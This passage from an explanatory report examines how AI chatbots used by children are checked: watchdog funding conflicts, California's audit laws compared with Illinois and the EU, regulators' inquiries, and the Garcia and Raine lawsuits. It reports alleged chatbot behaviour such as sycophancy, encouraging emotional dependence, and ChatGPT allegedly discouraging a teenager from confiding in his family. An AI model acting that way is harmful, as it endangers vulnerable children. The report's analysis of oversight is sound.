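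The rating of ChatGPT for Teens is the best evidence against crude favouritism. The Institute gave its lowest grade to a product OpenAI had designed for teenagers, five months after naming the OpenAI Foundation as a funder, and OpenAI publicly disputed the findings. But one harsh rating can't show that the Institute treats every funder this way, or whether ChatGPT-5 would have been rated "unacceptable" instead of "high risk" if the OpenAI Foundation had given nothing. To detect bias, someone would need to know what rating each product deserved.

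A blind test would be a better check for bias. The Institute could remove the product names from its transcripts and ask a second team to rate them. If the second team were consistently harsher than the first on the funders' products, but not on the others, that would be good evidence of bias. Finding no such difference would not rule bias out, because experienced testers might recognise a chatbot from its style, and the transcripts would still reflect any bias in the choice of prompts.

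### Money from rivals and rewards for alarm

A donor may also want a watchdog to be harsh on a competitor's product. OpenAI has made this accusation against its own critics. It subpoenaed Encode, the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity (CANI) and other small groups that opposed its move towards a for-profit structure, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*. Ann O'Leary, the lawyer who later signed the coalition's state filing, said OpenAI wanted to know who funded the groups and whether their backers held stakes in its competitors.

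The groups denied any ties to Elon Musk or Meta, and some of OpenAI's evidence was very weak. OpenAI suspected a link to Musk partly because CANI's chair lives in a house owned by Tesla Place, LLC. The elderly couple behind that company told The San Francisco Standard that they had named it after their street, which used to be Tesla Street. The Decoder calls the episode absurd, but it is fair to ask who funds a group, and the coalition's recruits would have benefited from asking whether OpenAI funded the coalition.

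The same question applies to the Youth AI Safety Institute, because its funders include OpenAI and Anthropic, which compete with each other. A bad rating for ChatGPT could send users to Claude, so each company could gain if the institute treated the other harshly. Having both as funders probably helps, since each would object to favours for the other. But it doesn't help where their interests agree. No chatbot company would welcome a standard that every chatbot fails, or a finding that children under 16 should not use general-purpose chatbots at all.

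Watchdogs also have reasons to exaggerate. A rating of "unacceptable" gets into the news, while a finding that a product is fairly safe may not. Worried parents are also more likely to donate. Common Sense Media campaigns for stricter chatbot laws, and bad ratings help its case. These incentives would remain even if the Institute refused all company money.

A watchdog's incentive to raise alarm doesn't cancel out its incentive to please funders, because it could be alarmist about companies that give it nothing and gentle with those that pay. One useful sign of trustworthiness is that a watchdog reports good results when it finds them. The Institute's assessment of ChatGPT for Teens was harsh, but it also recorded some things that the product did well.

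### Ways to reduce the conflict

A calculation with invented numbers helps compare the remedies. Suppose a funder gives a watchdog $1 million a year, and an honest but harsh rating of the funder's product has a 30% chance of ending that funding. The harsh rating then costs the watchdog $300,000 on average. If a dishonestly soft rating has a 5% chance of being exposed, and the scandal would cost $10 million in other donations, the soft rating costs $500,000 on average. The watchdog therefore loses less money by being honest.

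If the funder gives $8 million instead, an honest rating costs the watchdog $2.4 million on average, and a soft rating becomes cheaper. The two choices cost the same when the funder gives about $1.7 million. This calculation exaggerates the temptation, because people who work for children's charities usually care about more than money. But it shows that a remedy can change the size of a funder's contribution, the chance that the funder leaves, and the chance that someone exposes a soft rating.

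Disclosure is the easiest remedy, and it works best next to the endorsement itself. Meta could have identified the PTA as a group it sponsors in the same sentence that quoted it. The Institute could print a funder's share of its budget beside each rating of that funder's product. Readers would then know to look harder, but they might not know how much to discount what they read, and some would dismiss an accurate rating because of a small grant.

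A cap on each funder's share would make the Institute less dependent on any one of them. With a 5% cap, nobody could give more than $1 million of its $20 million budget. The Institute would need at least 20 funders, which takes time to arrange, and it might have to run fewer tests in the meantime. The industry's total share needs a limit too, because ten AI companies giving 5% each would still supply half the budget. Multi-year grants that funders can't cancel would also help, since a company angry about one rating couldn't withdraw its money at once.

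With a pooled levy, every AI company would pay into a common fund according to its size, and an independent body would distribute the money to testers. A company could no longer punish a tester by withdrawing its funding, much as the factories in Gujarat lost control over their auditors' pay. The levy would also be fairer, because companies that now give nothing to watchdogs still benefit from shared safety tests. But it would require a law to make companies pay, and the body distributing the money would itself have to be independent of them.

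In November 2026, OpenAI voluntarily promised $2 million to an international research network on AI and children for shared tools to measure risks and benefits, according to its *Supporting research on AI and children's safety*. EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety* reports that the research teams keep control of their conclusions and will publish negative or inconclusive findings. These are good terms, and a promise to publish unwelcome results is better than a general statement of independence, but OpenAI still decides whether to fund the network again.

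Publishing methods and transcripts makes a soft rating easier to expose. If publishing raised the chance of exposure in the invented example from 5% to 30%, a soft rating would cost $3 million on average, and an honest rating would cost less even with an $8 million funder. The Institute plans to release open-source tests that developers can run on their own models, and outsiders could use the same tests to check its results. It would have to keep some prompts private, as CAREBench does, but it could show them to an outside reviewer.

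Public funding would remove the companies from the arrangement. Reed told Hendrix that it would be "great if government did this", but that the work is hard for a government and the current one isn't inclined to do it. He counts about a dozen national AI safety institutes, all focused on national security and existential risks rather than immediate harm to children.

Government funding can also be difficult, because a government may want its country's AI industry to succeed and can withdraw money for political reasons. LAist, a public radio outlet, lost $1.7 million a year when Congress took back funding it had already approved. A publicly funded watchdog would need a budget fixed for several years. Otherwise, a legislator could cut its funding, as a company can when a private watchdog angers it.

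## What do laws requiring independent audits add?

A nonprofit that tests chatbots needs money and often the company's cooperation, and it can lose both if it publishes a harsh report. A law can make the company accept an audit and pay for it. One such law, California's SB 1119, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 10, 2026, requires large companies to have an independent auditor examine how their companion chatbots protect children. Unlike nonprofits, the auditor will have a legal right to see internal documents. But the company will still choose the auditor, and the public will see only a summary that the company publishes.

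### How California came to require audits

Early versions of SB 243, California's first chatbot law, called for regular third-party audits, but the legislature dropped the audits before passing the bill in 2025. That autumn, Governor Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, and said he wanted to develop another bill in 2026.

Common Sense Media had sponsored the vetoed bill and OpenAI's lobbyists had opposed it, so KQED called it a surprise when the two joined forces. Each had drafted its own ballot measure, which would have let California's voters pass a law directly. On January 9, 2026, Common Sense Media (2026) announced that they had merged their measures into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. It would have required age assurance and parental controls, provided for independent audits, and barred companies from manipulating children through emotional dependency or simulated romance.

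Child-safety advocates and civil society groups objected to the ballot measure that Common Sense Media and OpenAI had proposed. They wanted the issue to go through the normal legislative process, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Business groups also preferred the legislature. In the California Chamber of Commerce's letter *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026), an industry coalition complained that the ballot proposals would have limited the legislature's role. Lobbyists can ask legislators to amend a bill, but voters can only accept or reject a ballot measure as it stands. The two sponsors abandoned the measure, and SB 1119 built on its framework.

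The new bill passed the Senate 39-0 and the Assembly 64-4, according to the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*, a press release from the bill's three authors. They named it Adam's Law after Adam Raine, the California teenager whose parents had sued OpenAI.

Its audit rules became much weaker over the summer. The version the Assembly committee analysed in July required an audit every year. The state attorney general would have written regulations for the audits, received the reports and published an annual account of them. The reports would have been confidential, but the attorney general could have shared them with researchers who agreed to keep them private, and other researchers could have studied anonymised data. The final law kept the reports confidential but removed the researchers' access.

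Successive digests of the bill, collected by CalMatters (2026), show when some of the other changes happened. Amendments on August 17 removed the attorney general's annual report. On August 28, three days before the final votes, legislators deleted the requirement for auditors to send their reports to the attorney general, who must now have a reason to ask for one. They also deleted a general duty to ensure that a chatbot did not pose an unreasonable risk of harm to minors. An auditor will therefore check whether a company has taken particular precautions rather than whether its chatbot is reasonably safe overall.

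Some of these changes may have been made to save money, since the Senate Committee on Appropriations warned in *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) in May that the annual report would bring "major costs" every year. Lobbying may explain others. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom* cites a Politico report that OpenAI's chief executive tried to speak to the governor in the week of the last amendments. A person familiar with the matter denied that the two men spoke directly that week, and there is no public evidence that OpenAI obtained any of the changes.

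OpenAI did support the resulting bill. Its August 28 letter to Newsom, *Senate Bill 1119 (Padilla, Wicks, Bauer-Kahan)* (2026), listed independent audits among the provisions the company favoured. That support may well be sincere, since the law binds OpenAI's competitors too, but the letter doesn't show whether OpenAI would have supported the July version.

### What the final law requires

The enacted text of SB 1119 contains two versions of the audit rules. The shorter version will apply because Newsom signed another bill, AB 1405, on September 9, and AB 1405 supplies the rules about auditors. The more detailed version would have applied only if AB 1405 had failed. The official digest of SB 1119 still lists a requirement that the lead auditor certify the results under penalty of perjury, but that requirement appears only in the more detailed version.

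The audits cover companies that let children in California use a companion chatbot. Until 2032, companies with revenue below $500 million in the previous year are exempt. Character.AI, whose app and business sold for about $32 million, would almost certainly have been exempt even if it had still admitted children.

Companies that bar children are exempt, whatever their size. As the lawyers Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law*, such a company only has to follow the age-assurance rules and publish a description of how it does so. Those rules may be fairly strict, since California's proposed regulations would not let a website rely on users to state their own age. But no auditor will check whether the bar works, and if it doesn't, thousands of children could be talking to a chatbot that the company never designed for them.

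For chatbots already on the market, the first audit is due by January 1, 2029, a year and a half after most of the law's new duties begin. A company that launches its first chatbot after that date needs an audit before the launch. Audits then follow every two years. A company must also get an audit before releasing a major update if its own risk assessment shows that the update increases the danger to children.

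That last rule depends on the company foreseeing the problem. If a company released an update in 2030 like the sycophantic one OpenAI withdrew in April 2025, and its assessment had missed the danger, the law would not require a new audit before the release. The next regular audit could be almost two years away.

The auditor must report whether the company has "established and adhered to policies and practices" that comply with the law. Some of the law's requirements are precise. A child's account must have notifications turned off and limit use to one hour per session and two hours per day, unless a parent changes the settings. Other requirements call for judgment. A company must take reasonable measures against 14 kinds of chatbot behaviour, including simulated romantic interest, discouraging a child from taking breaks, and praise that is "disproportionate to the context".

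These rules replace SB 243's protections for known minors, such as the break reminder every three hours. The change appears to leave a six-month gap, because the old protections end when SB 1119 takes effect on January 1, 2027, and most of the new ones begin on July 1. A company could legally stop the reminders during that time, although it might keep them because it will soon need them again.

The company has to arrange the audit, so in practice it chooses and pays the auditor. Under the rules in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an auditor can't assess its own work or have a financial or business tie to the company that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. People can't audit an area of a company that they helped run in the previous 12 months, or look for a job there during the audit. But the law doesn't expressly ban fees that depend on the result. The unused version of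 SB 1119's audit rules did, and losing that ban is probably the worst effect of the switch.

Timing is also a problem. AB 1405's independence rules apply to registered auditors, and the state has until January 1, 2029, the day the first audits are due, to open its register. A company could hire an unregistered auditor in 2028. SB 1119 would still require that auditor to be independent, but AB 1405's detailed rules might not apply.

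Within 30 business days of the audit's completion, the company must send the attorney general a summary, which it writes itself. An officer must attest that the summary is accurate, but not under penalty of perjury. Within 90 days the company must also post a high-level summary on its website. The authors' press release says that audit findings go to the attorney general, but they arrive only in the company's summary unless the attorney general demands the full report "for cause". The company may redact trade secrets and private information before handing over the full report.

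An adverse finding doesn't automatically lead to a penalty. The attorney general or a local prosecutor has to sue. They can seek the penalties proposed in July, which are up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and up to $15,000 for an intentional one. It isn't clear how a court would count the children affected by a missing audit. Families can sue over harm caused by the lack of some safeguards, but not over the audit itself.

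### Audits in Illinois, New York and Europe

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) has a stricter audit rule, but for a different danger. It applies to companies that train the most powerful AI models and addresses catastrophic risk, meaning a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must also involve something like a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping human control. A chatbot that encouraged 60 teenagers to kill themselves in 60 separate conversations would not meet this definition.

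| | California, SB 1119 | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | Harm to children from companion chatbots | Catastrophes involving the most powerful models |
| Companies covered | Those that admit children and, until 2032, have revenue of at least $500 million | Those that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and have revenue above $500 million |
| First audits | By January 2029 for existing chatbots | From January 2028 |
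| Frequency | Every two years, and before some updates | Every year |
| Fees that depend on the result | Not expressly banned | Banned |
| What the public sees | The company's summary | A summary and the report itself, with redactions |
| Penalty for skipping an audit | Up to $5,000 or $15,000 per affected child, if a court finds that children were affected | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |

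Illinois also counts the revenue of a company's affiliates, while California's audit rule doesn't mention them. A large technology company might therefore try to avoid California's audit by running its chatbot through a small subsidiary.

The biggest difference is that Illinois requires the company to publish the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. The company can black out trade secrets and anything that would endanger security, but must describe what kind of information it removed and why. A journalist will be able to compare the report with the company's summary. In California, only the attorney general can make that comparison, and only after finding a reason to ask for the report.

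These audits still check a company against a plan it wrote itself. Illinois's law specifies the topics the safety plan must cover, such as how the company decides that a model is dangerous, but the company sets the thresholds. California's law is better in this respect because the legislature wrote many of the rules. An auditor there can't pass a company that lets its chatbot flirt with 13-year-olds just because the company's own policy permits it.

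New York's legislators also considered requiring audits of powerful models, but dropped the requirement from the RAISE Act before passing it in 2025. The largest developers will probably be subject to the Illinois rule anyway, because few of them could give up doing business in that state.

The European Union has more experience with required audits. Since 2023, its Digital Services Act has required the largest online platforms and search engines to pay for a yearly independent audit, which covers their protection of minors among many other duties. The companies choose their auditors but can't make the fee depend on the result, and they must publish the reports with any necessary redactions.

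The effect of the European audits is hard to judge because the European Commission also investigates companies itself. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for breaking the law. The audits can't have prompted that case, because the Commission announced its preliminary findings in July 2024, months before the first audit reports came out. The case concerned transparency and deceptive design rather than children, but it suggests that a determined regulator is valuable even where every large platform has an auditor.

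### The case against compulsory audits

Industry groups objected that SB 1119 was too prescriptive and burdensome. Audits cost money that a company could spend on making its chatbot safer, and a company that operates in many places may have to pay for several similar audits. SB 1119 partly addresses these costs by letting one audit cover several comparable chatbots and by accepting an audit done under another law if its scope is similar enough.

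The direct cost should also be small for the companies covered. The smallest of them has about $1 billion in revenue over the two years between audits, so if a thorough audit costs $2 million, it would take 0.2% of that. Preparing the documents might cost more than the auditor's fee, but the law requires the company to write most of them anyway.

The burden on start-ups is a more serious problem. The American Innovators Network, which represents start-ups, argued that the bill would impose disproportionate costs on them, according to the Assembly committee's analysis. An audit that is a minor expense for a large company could take most of a small company's money. The exemption until 2032 deals with this, and small companies must still assess risks and install the same safeguards in the meantime.

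But a small company whose only product is a companion app probably has the strongest incentive to ignore emotional dependence, and for several years nobody will audit it. A threshold based on the number of children using a chatbot would fit the danger better than one based on revenue. An app with a million teenage users and $20 million in revenue could pay for a simplified audit of its most important safeguards. After 2032 the law will be too strict with small companies, because even a two-person start-up will need a full audit before it can launch a chatbot for children.

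Companies also worry that auditors could leak trade secrets. SB 1119 lets companies require auditors to read documents on company premises, limit what they copy and sign confidentiality agreements. These precautions seem reasonable, as long as companies don't use them to make audits impractically slow.

Secrecy about the findings is harder to defend. The legislature declared that limiting public access was necessary to protect companies' proprietary information. Yet Illinois protects the same kind of information with redactions, for models whose details are at least as sensitive. A finding that a chatbot's parental alerts often fail is not a trade secret. If a finding involves a prompt that defeats a chatbot's safeguards, the company could redact the prompt and publish the rest.

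Another objection is that auditors will check paperwork and miss what happens to children. The chemical industry supports this worry, since certification by outside auditors had no discernible effect on its emissions or accidents. SB 1119 defines its audit as an assessment of "internal controls, processes, and systems", which sounds very similar to the chemical industry's certification. The auditor has to describe the tests the company ran on its safeguards, but doesn't have to run any of its own.

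The law's precise rules reduce this danger. An auditor can open a child's account and check whether the chatbot stops after an hour, so a well-written policy isn't enough to pass. The danger is much greater for flattery or emotional reliance. A company could show the auditor a policy against excessive praise, a training manual and a favourable test result while its chatbot kept telling a lonely 14-year-old that nobody else understood her. Audits for these harms are only as reliable as their tests, and the best chatbot tests still define failure differently.

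### Who is qualified to do the work

Perhaps the most practical objection is that AI auditing is not an established profession. Few people understand both language models and suicidal teenagers, and many of those who do already work for AI companies. If every large operator needs an audit by January 2029, some may hire auditors who aren't qualified.

AB 1405's register will help the state find out who these auditors are, but they don't have to pass an examination to join it. An applicant must submit contact details, any certifications, a description of its services in up to 500 words, and its standard procedures. Auditors must have the necessary skills and follow recognised standards where suitable ones exist. The state will publish a notice that registration is not an endorsement.

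The register's fees could also make the shortage worse. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reported that an earlier version of the scheme would cost the state $5 million to $10 million a year. The final law allows the state to recover its reasonable costs through registration fees. If only 20 auditors registered and split a $5 million bill equally, each would pay $250,000 a year. A large accounting firm could afford that, but a university clinic specialising in adolescent mental health probably couldn't.

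A third law, SB 813, is more demanding. It requires the state to set criteria by 2028 for "independent verification organisations" with proven expertise in assessing AI risks, and to create procedures for suspending those that have conflicts of interest or misrepresent their work. The organisations can charge market rates, but their pay can't depend on the result. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), which reproduces the law, shows that companies don't have to use them.

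If somebody sues over harm from an AI system, SB 813 makes an audit under the recognised standards relevant but not conclusive evidence. That could give careful companies a reason to hire better auditors than the law requires, but careless companies can still use the cheapest registered auditor they can find.

SB 813 requires the state to set up working groups to help write these standards, and their members must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers know things that officials don't, but they may favour tests that their products already pass. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, defended the two laws by arguing that "we cannot expect industry to simply grade its own homework", as Ramos reports in *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. If companies dominate the working groups, they could still influence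 their own audit results by deciding what the tests cover.

### How the Californian audits compare with the seven conditions

The seven conditions for a credible check give a mixed verdict on SB 1119 and AB 1405.

| Condition | What the two laws provide | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Independence in selection and payment | Rules against conflicts of interest, but the company chooses and pays the auditor | Not met |
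| Access | A right to all "reasonably necessary" documentation, but no express right to see conversations or test the model | Partly met |
| Competence | A general duty to have the right skills, with no examination | Partly met |
| An external standard | Rules written by the legislature, some of them vague | Mostly met |
| Publication | Compulsory summaries, written by the company | Partly met |
| Consequences | Large possible penalties, but none that follow automatically | Left mainly to the attorney general |
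| Oversight of the checker | Investigation of complaints, but no routine repetition of the auditor's work | Not met |

A lack of independence is the most worrying failure because it can undermine the rest of the audit. When factories in Gujarat picked and paid their own auditors, the auditors reported only about a third of the violations. Under California's rules, a company that dislikes an honest report can hire a different firm two years later.

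Relying on the company's summary also weakens the penalties. In the earlier invented example, honest auditing raised the expected penalty for breaking a rule to 2.43, well above the company's gain of 1, but only if the regulator received the auditor's report. If the company's summary gave the attorney general enough reason to request the full report only 40% of the time, the expected penalty would fall to 0.97, which is again less than the company's gain.

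Auditors have a stronger claim to conversations from some of the worst cases. SB 1119 requires a company to keep the relevant conversations for at least three years if it has warned a parent about an imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, or knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with its chatbot. An auditor could reasonably argue that these records are necessary documentation. But a company that responds to a threat by connecting the child to a crisis line, without telling a parent, may not have to keep the conversation, and the rule doesn't cover children whose distress the company never noticed. To find those children, the auditor would need a random sample of other conversations, which a company could refuse to provide on the grounds that the law mentions only documentation.

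California could fix some of these problems without passing another law. The Government Operations Agency, which will run the register, can adopt stricter standards of independence. It could ban fees that depend on the result and limit how many years a firm can audit the same company.

Even then, licensed accountants might escape the new standards. AB 1405 treats them as meeting all its independence rules if they follow the standards of their own profession. If the agency receives a complaint and decides that an accountant has broken the law, it has to refer the case to the state accountancy board instead of removing the firm from the register. This isn't unreasonable, since accountants have long experience of auditing and can lose their licences. But large accounting firms are likely to do many of the audits, and their professional rules were not written for chatbots.

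How much the audits matter in practice will depend on the attorney general. By January 2028, the office must open a system for complaints about companion chatbots. A complaint from a parent, or a nonprofit's test showing that crisis alerts don't work, could give the office the cause it needs to demand a full audit report. If the report showed that the company had known about the fault for a year, prosecutors would have much better evidence of an intentional violation, which carries three times the penalty of a negligent one.

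## What can regulators and courts do that private watchdogs cannot?

Public bodies can have the power to compel a company to hand over information, order it to change or withdraw a product, and make it pay penalties or damages. A private watchdog can only ask for these things and publicise a refusal. For example, California's attorney general will be able to demand a chatbot company's full audit report and sue over what it shows, while the Youth AI Safety Institute can do neither.

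### How Australia rejected the industry's rules

Australia's regulator, eSafety, can refuse to register an industry code that lacks "appropriate community safeguards". In April 2022 it asked six trade associations to write codes on the worst illegal material, including child sexual abuse material, and they produced eight. At the end of May 2023, eSafety accepted five, rejected two, and sent the search engine code back for revision because the draft did not properly cover the generative AI that search companies were adding.

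One of the rejected codes covered most apps and websites, as well as storage services such as iCloud. According to eSafety's *Summary of Reasons* (2023), the draft required the riskiest services to look for known abuse images but exempted ordinary storage services, although offenders share images there by passing around login details. eSafety asked the associations to close this gap, but they declined, citing privacy and differences between services. eSafety replied that software can compare hashes without reviewing the files' contents. The privacy concern has some basis because the software still has to check everybody's files, but many companies already used such tools.

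The draft also excused a storage service from enforcing its own rules if the provider believed it could not review the material. eSafety feared that companies would use the design of their services as an excuse and make no effort to change that design.

The regulator then wrote binding standards for both groups of services, which took effect in December 2024 and also cover some generative AI. Its refusal had force because it could write the rules itself. If a nonprofit had rejected the draft codes, the companies could have adopted them anyway. But the standards took effect two years and eight months after the first request, and ChatGPT was released during that time.

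### Questions that companies had to answer

On October 16, 2025, eSafety sent compulsory notices to four AI companion companies, asking about their staff, age checks, models and filters during the previous three months. Someone testing a chatbot from outside can learn very little about these things. The table shows some of the companies' answers, as reported in eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*.

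| | Character.AI | Chai | Nomi | Chub AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff responsible for safety | 37 | 6.5 | None dedicated, out of 7 employees | None dedicated |
| Robust age checks | No | No | No | No |
| Directed users to help when it detected self-harm | Yes | No, according to eSafety | No | No |
| Filtered output for new child sexual abuse material | Yes | Yes, except on one model hosted by a partner | On half its models | No |

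Nomi usually gave a seven-day suspension to users who repeatedly tried to generate child sexual abuse material. Neither Nomi nor Chai told eSafety that it reported such material to the authorities. Character.AI had the most safeguards of the four, but it confirmed 1,527 user reports about child sexual exploitation and 642 about self-harm in three months.

eSafety did not test whether the answers were true, and at least one of them is disputed. The regulator lists Chai among the apps that didn't direct users to help. But Chai said that when it detected an intention to self-harm, it switched the user to a different model, which provided "resources and de-escalation". An outside tester with a Chai account could probably have settled this in an afternoon.

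Some companies changed their products. Chai stopped offering free access in Australia, and Character.AI introduced age checks there in early 2026. Character.AI was also facing lawsuits in the United States, so its change can't be attributed to eSafety alone. Chub AI blocked Australian users on October 1, after eSafety had contacted it but before the formal notice. Until then, Australians who searched for some of its restricted characters saw the message "Please use a VPN". Teenagers could presumably still use a VPN to get around the block.

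The four companies also serve a small part of the market. In eSafety's survey of 1,950 Australian children aged 10 to 17, 79% had used an AI assistant or companion, but only 8% had used a companion. The notices therefore reveal little about the products most children use.

A company that ignores such a notice may face only a small penalty. In 2023 eSafety fined X A$610,500 for failing to answer questions properly about child abuse material. X challenged the decision, and a court did not reject its appeal until July 2025. Breaking one of the codes or standards is riskier, because a court can impose a penalty of up to A$49.5 million for each breach. The last of the codes on pornography and self-harm material took effect in March 2026, and eSafety says it is using companies' answers to its notices to help enforce the rules.

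### The Federal Trade Commission's study

The FTC used a similar power in September 2025, when it sent orders about chatbots and children to Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The orders were for a study and did not accuse any company of breaking the law (Lennett, 2025, *FTC Opens Inquiry Into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children*).

In June 2026 the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told MLex (2026) that the companies were cooperating and that he expected to publish the report "sometime next year". That would be quick, since these studies usually take about five years. Ferguson said the agency had chosen only a few companies because he didn't want the report to describe an industry that no longer existed. The industry has already partly changed. Character.AI has barred children from open-ended chat and gone bankrupt, and OpenAI has launched a separate version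 of ChatGPT for teenagers.

Ferguson wants to finish learning about the industry before suing anyone. "I don't want to learn about the market through enforcement," he told MLex. He has good reason to wait, because a badly chosen case could produce a ruling that protects every chatbot company. But the study will take at least a year and possibly three, so a child who was 13 when it began could be 16 when the report comes out.

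The FTC's priorities also change with the people who run it. In December 2025 it cancelled its 2024 order against Rytr, a company whose AI tool people had used to write fake reviews. A company can therefore sometimes escape an order by waiting for an election to change the agency's leadership. The reversal isn't evidence of capture, since the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had openly opposed the original order.

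On September 30, 2026, the FTC confirmed that it had opened a second investigation, into OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. That investigation concerns risks to consumers in general, so it may not produce anything about children.

### Official action over Grok

Governments can block a product, which campaign groups cannot, and they can move much faster if they restrict it first and investigate later. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok in January 2026, within days of the outcry over its sexualised images, and restored access over the following weeks after X promised or introduced more safeguards. But a block is crude because it also stops people from using the chatbot for homework.

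Other authorities began formal investigations, which are not findings of guilt. Ofcom, which can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue, opened one into X on January 12. California's attorney general announced an investigation two days later and soon sent xAI a letter demanding that it stop producing illegal images. The letter was backed by the threat of a lawsuit but was not a court order. The European Commission opened its own case on January 26.

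### What 42 attorneys general asked for

The letter that 42 attorneys general sent to 13 AI companies in December 2025 had even less legal force. It asked for commitments by January 16, 2026, according to HMP Global's *US state attorneys-general demand better AI safeguards* (2026). The letter ends with "We respectfully urge you", as quoted in Inside Investigator's *Tong, 41 other AGs turn to AI execs in face of Trump EO*, although news reports often called its requests demands.

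According to PYMNTS, the attorneys general wanted companies to test models for sycophantic and delusional outputs before release, and to recall products if they couldn't control these outputs. They also wanted companies to notify users who had seen harmful outputs, and to let independent auditors examine the models and regulators review the results. Fox Rothschild's *40 State AGs Warn Against Delusional LLM Outputs* (2025) also lists staff training, a permanent on-screen warning and named executives responsible for the problem.

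None of these requests was binding, so a company could miss the January deadline without breaking the law. But the letter also warned companies that some chatbot conversations might violate existing laws. In many states it is a crime to coerce someone into suicide or encourage them to commit a crime, and states can sue over deceptive products. The request to stop chatbots from encouraging grooming or self-harm therefore had some basis in existing law, while the requests for recall procedures and named executives mostly went beyond it. California later needed new legislation to make audits compulsory for some companies.

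The letter was more worrying for the companies than a similar one from a nonprofit would have been, because its signatories can sue. In January 2026, Kentucky's attorney general became the first to sue Character.AI on behalf of a state, alleging that the app exposed children to sexual conduct and substance abuse, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation*. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in June.

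### The Garcia and Raine lawsuits

Families can sue AI companies without waiting for an official to act. Megan Garcia, the mother of Sewell Setzer, sued Character.AI, its founders and Google in October 2024. She alleged that the chatbot was a defective product, that the company had failed to warn families about it, and that this had caused her son's death. If a court treats a chatbot as a product, the company can be liable for a dangerous design even if no law specifically bans that design. Other lawsuits accuse companies of negligence and of falsely marketing chatbots as safe for children, according to Public Knowledge's *Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire*.

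Character.AI asked the court to dismiss the case under the First Amendment, arguing that a chatbot's words are speech and that its users have a right to receive them. This was a serious defence because American courts had rejected some earlier lawsuits that blamed songs or video games for violence and suicide.

In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case continue. She agreed that the company could rely on its users' rights but was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. She also allowed the product claims to the extent that they concerned the app's design, such as a failure to check ages, rather than the ideas it expressed.

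Conway decided only that the case could go on. She did not find that the chatbot had caused Sewell's death, or that AI output can never be protected speech. Her decision doesn't bind other judges, though they may find it persuasive.

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in California in August 2025. They alleged that ChatGPT had discouraged him from confiding in his family and had acted as what Semafor's *Uncommon bonds* calls a "suicide coach". According to their complaint, OpenAI's moderation system flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm, but the company never ended the conversations. They later added an allegation that OpenAI had knowingly weakened its safeguards.

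OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused the death. It said in a court filing that the chatbot had urged Adam to seek help more than 100 times, that he had been at risk before he used it, and that he had broken the company's terms of use. Both sides can be right about what the chatbot wrote, because a long series of conversations can contain many referrals to a crisis line and also many dangerous replies. A trial is meant to decide which of these mattered more.

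### How settlement can end disclosure

Through a process called discovery, each side in a lawsuit can question the other's witnesses under oath and require it to produce documents, including internal emails that outside testers would not see. Emails showing that some Meta staff had objected to romantic chatbots for minors became public because New Mexico's attorney general filed them in court.

Garcia and Raine have revealed less about the companies' internal decisions. Most of what the public knows from the two cases comes from the boys' conversations, which their families quoted in the complaints. Companies can also ask a judge to keep documents confidential during a case, and many judges agree.

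Character.AI agreed in January 2026 to settle five cases, including Garcia's, according to Egypt Independent's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026). A settlement can compensate a family quickly and spare it a painful trial. But it usually ends discovery, so documents not yet filed in open court may never become public. No jury will decide whether the chatbot caused Sewell's death, and no higher court will review Conway's ruling in his case.

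Cases with the most revealing documents may be the most likely to settle. Suppose, for illustration, that a family has a 50% chance of winning $10 million and a trial would cost each side $1 million. The family can expect to gain $4 million from a trial and the company to lose $6 million, so any settlement between those figures leaves both better off. If the trial would also reveal documents that cost the company another $3 million in lost customers and new lawsuits, whoever wins, the company would pay up to $9 million to settle. Other parents would benefit from seeing the documents, but they have no part in the negotiation.

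This problem may be smaller in state lawsuits, because an attorney general is supposed to represent those other parents and can insist on publishing evidence as part of a settlement. But attorneys general are also politicians, and some may prefer a quick settlement to a long trial.

Bankruptcy can also limit what courts achieve for families. It normally pauses private lawsuits, and families who have not been paid have to join the other creditors. Character.AI reported assets of $50 million to $100 million, according to Egypt Independent, so families who won a large verdict against it might have collected much less than the court awarded.

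The bankruptcy court has given the states some influence over what happens to the children's data. Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* reports that the court, at the states' urging, ordered the appointment of a privacy ombudsman to examine any sale of user accounts and chats. It also reports that a judge approved Smirks and Pangs Acquisition as the lead bidder only after the company had revealed its financial backer, the investment firm Octave Advisors. A nonprofit couldn't have forced that disclosure, though it could have raised the states' objection that the proposed terms would not oblige a buyer to honour users' requests to delete their data. Character.AI says that its privacy policy still protects them.

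### Slow cases and small staffs

By June 2026, families had filed at least 20 wrongful death cases against AI companies, according to MLex. Axios' *Judges may shape AI safety before Congress does* (2026) suggests that judges' rulings could become the standard if legislators don't act. This would be a slow way to make rules. Garcia's case settled after about 15 months, before reaching a jury. Judges can also rule only on the disputes that people bring, and most families whose child has become dependent on a chatbot will never sue.

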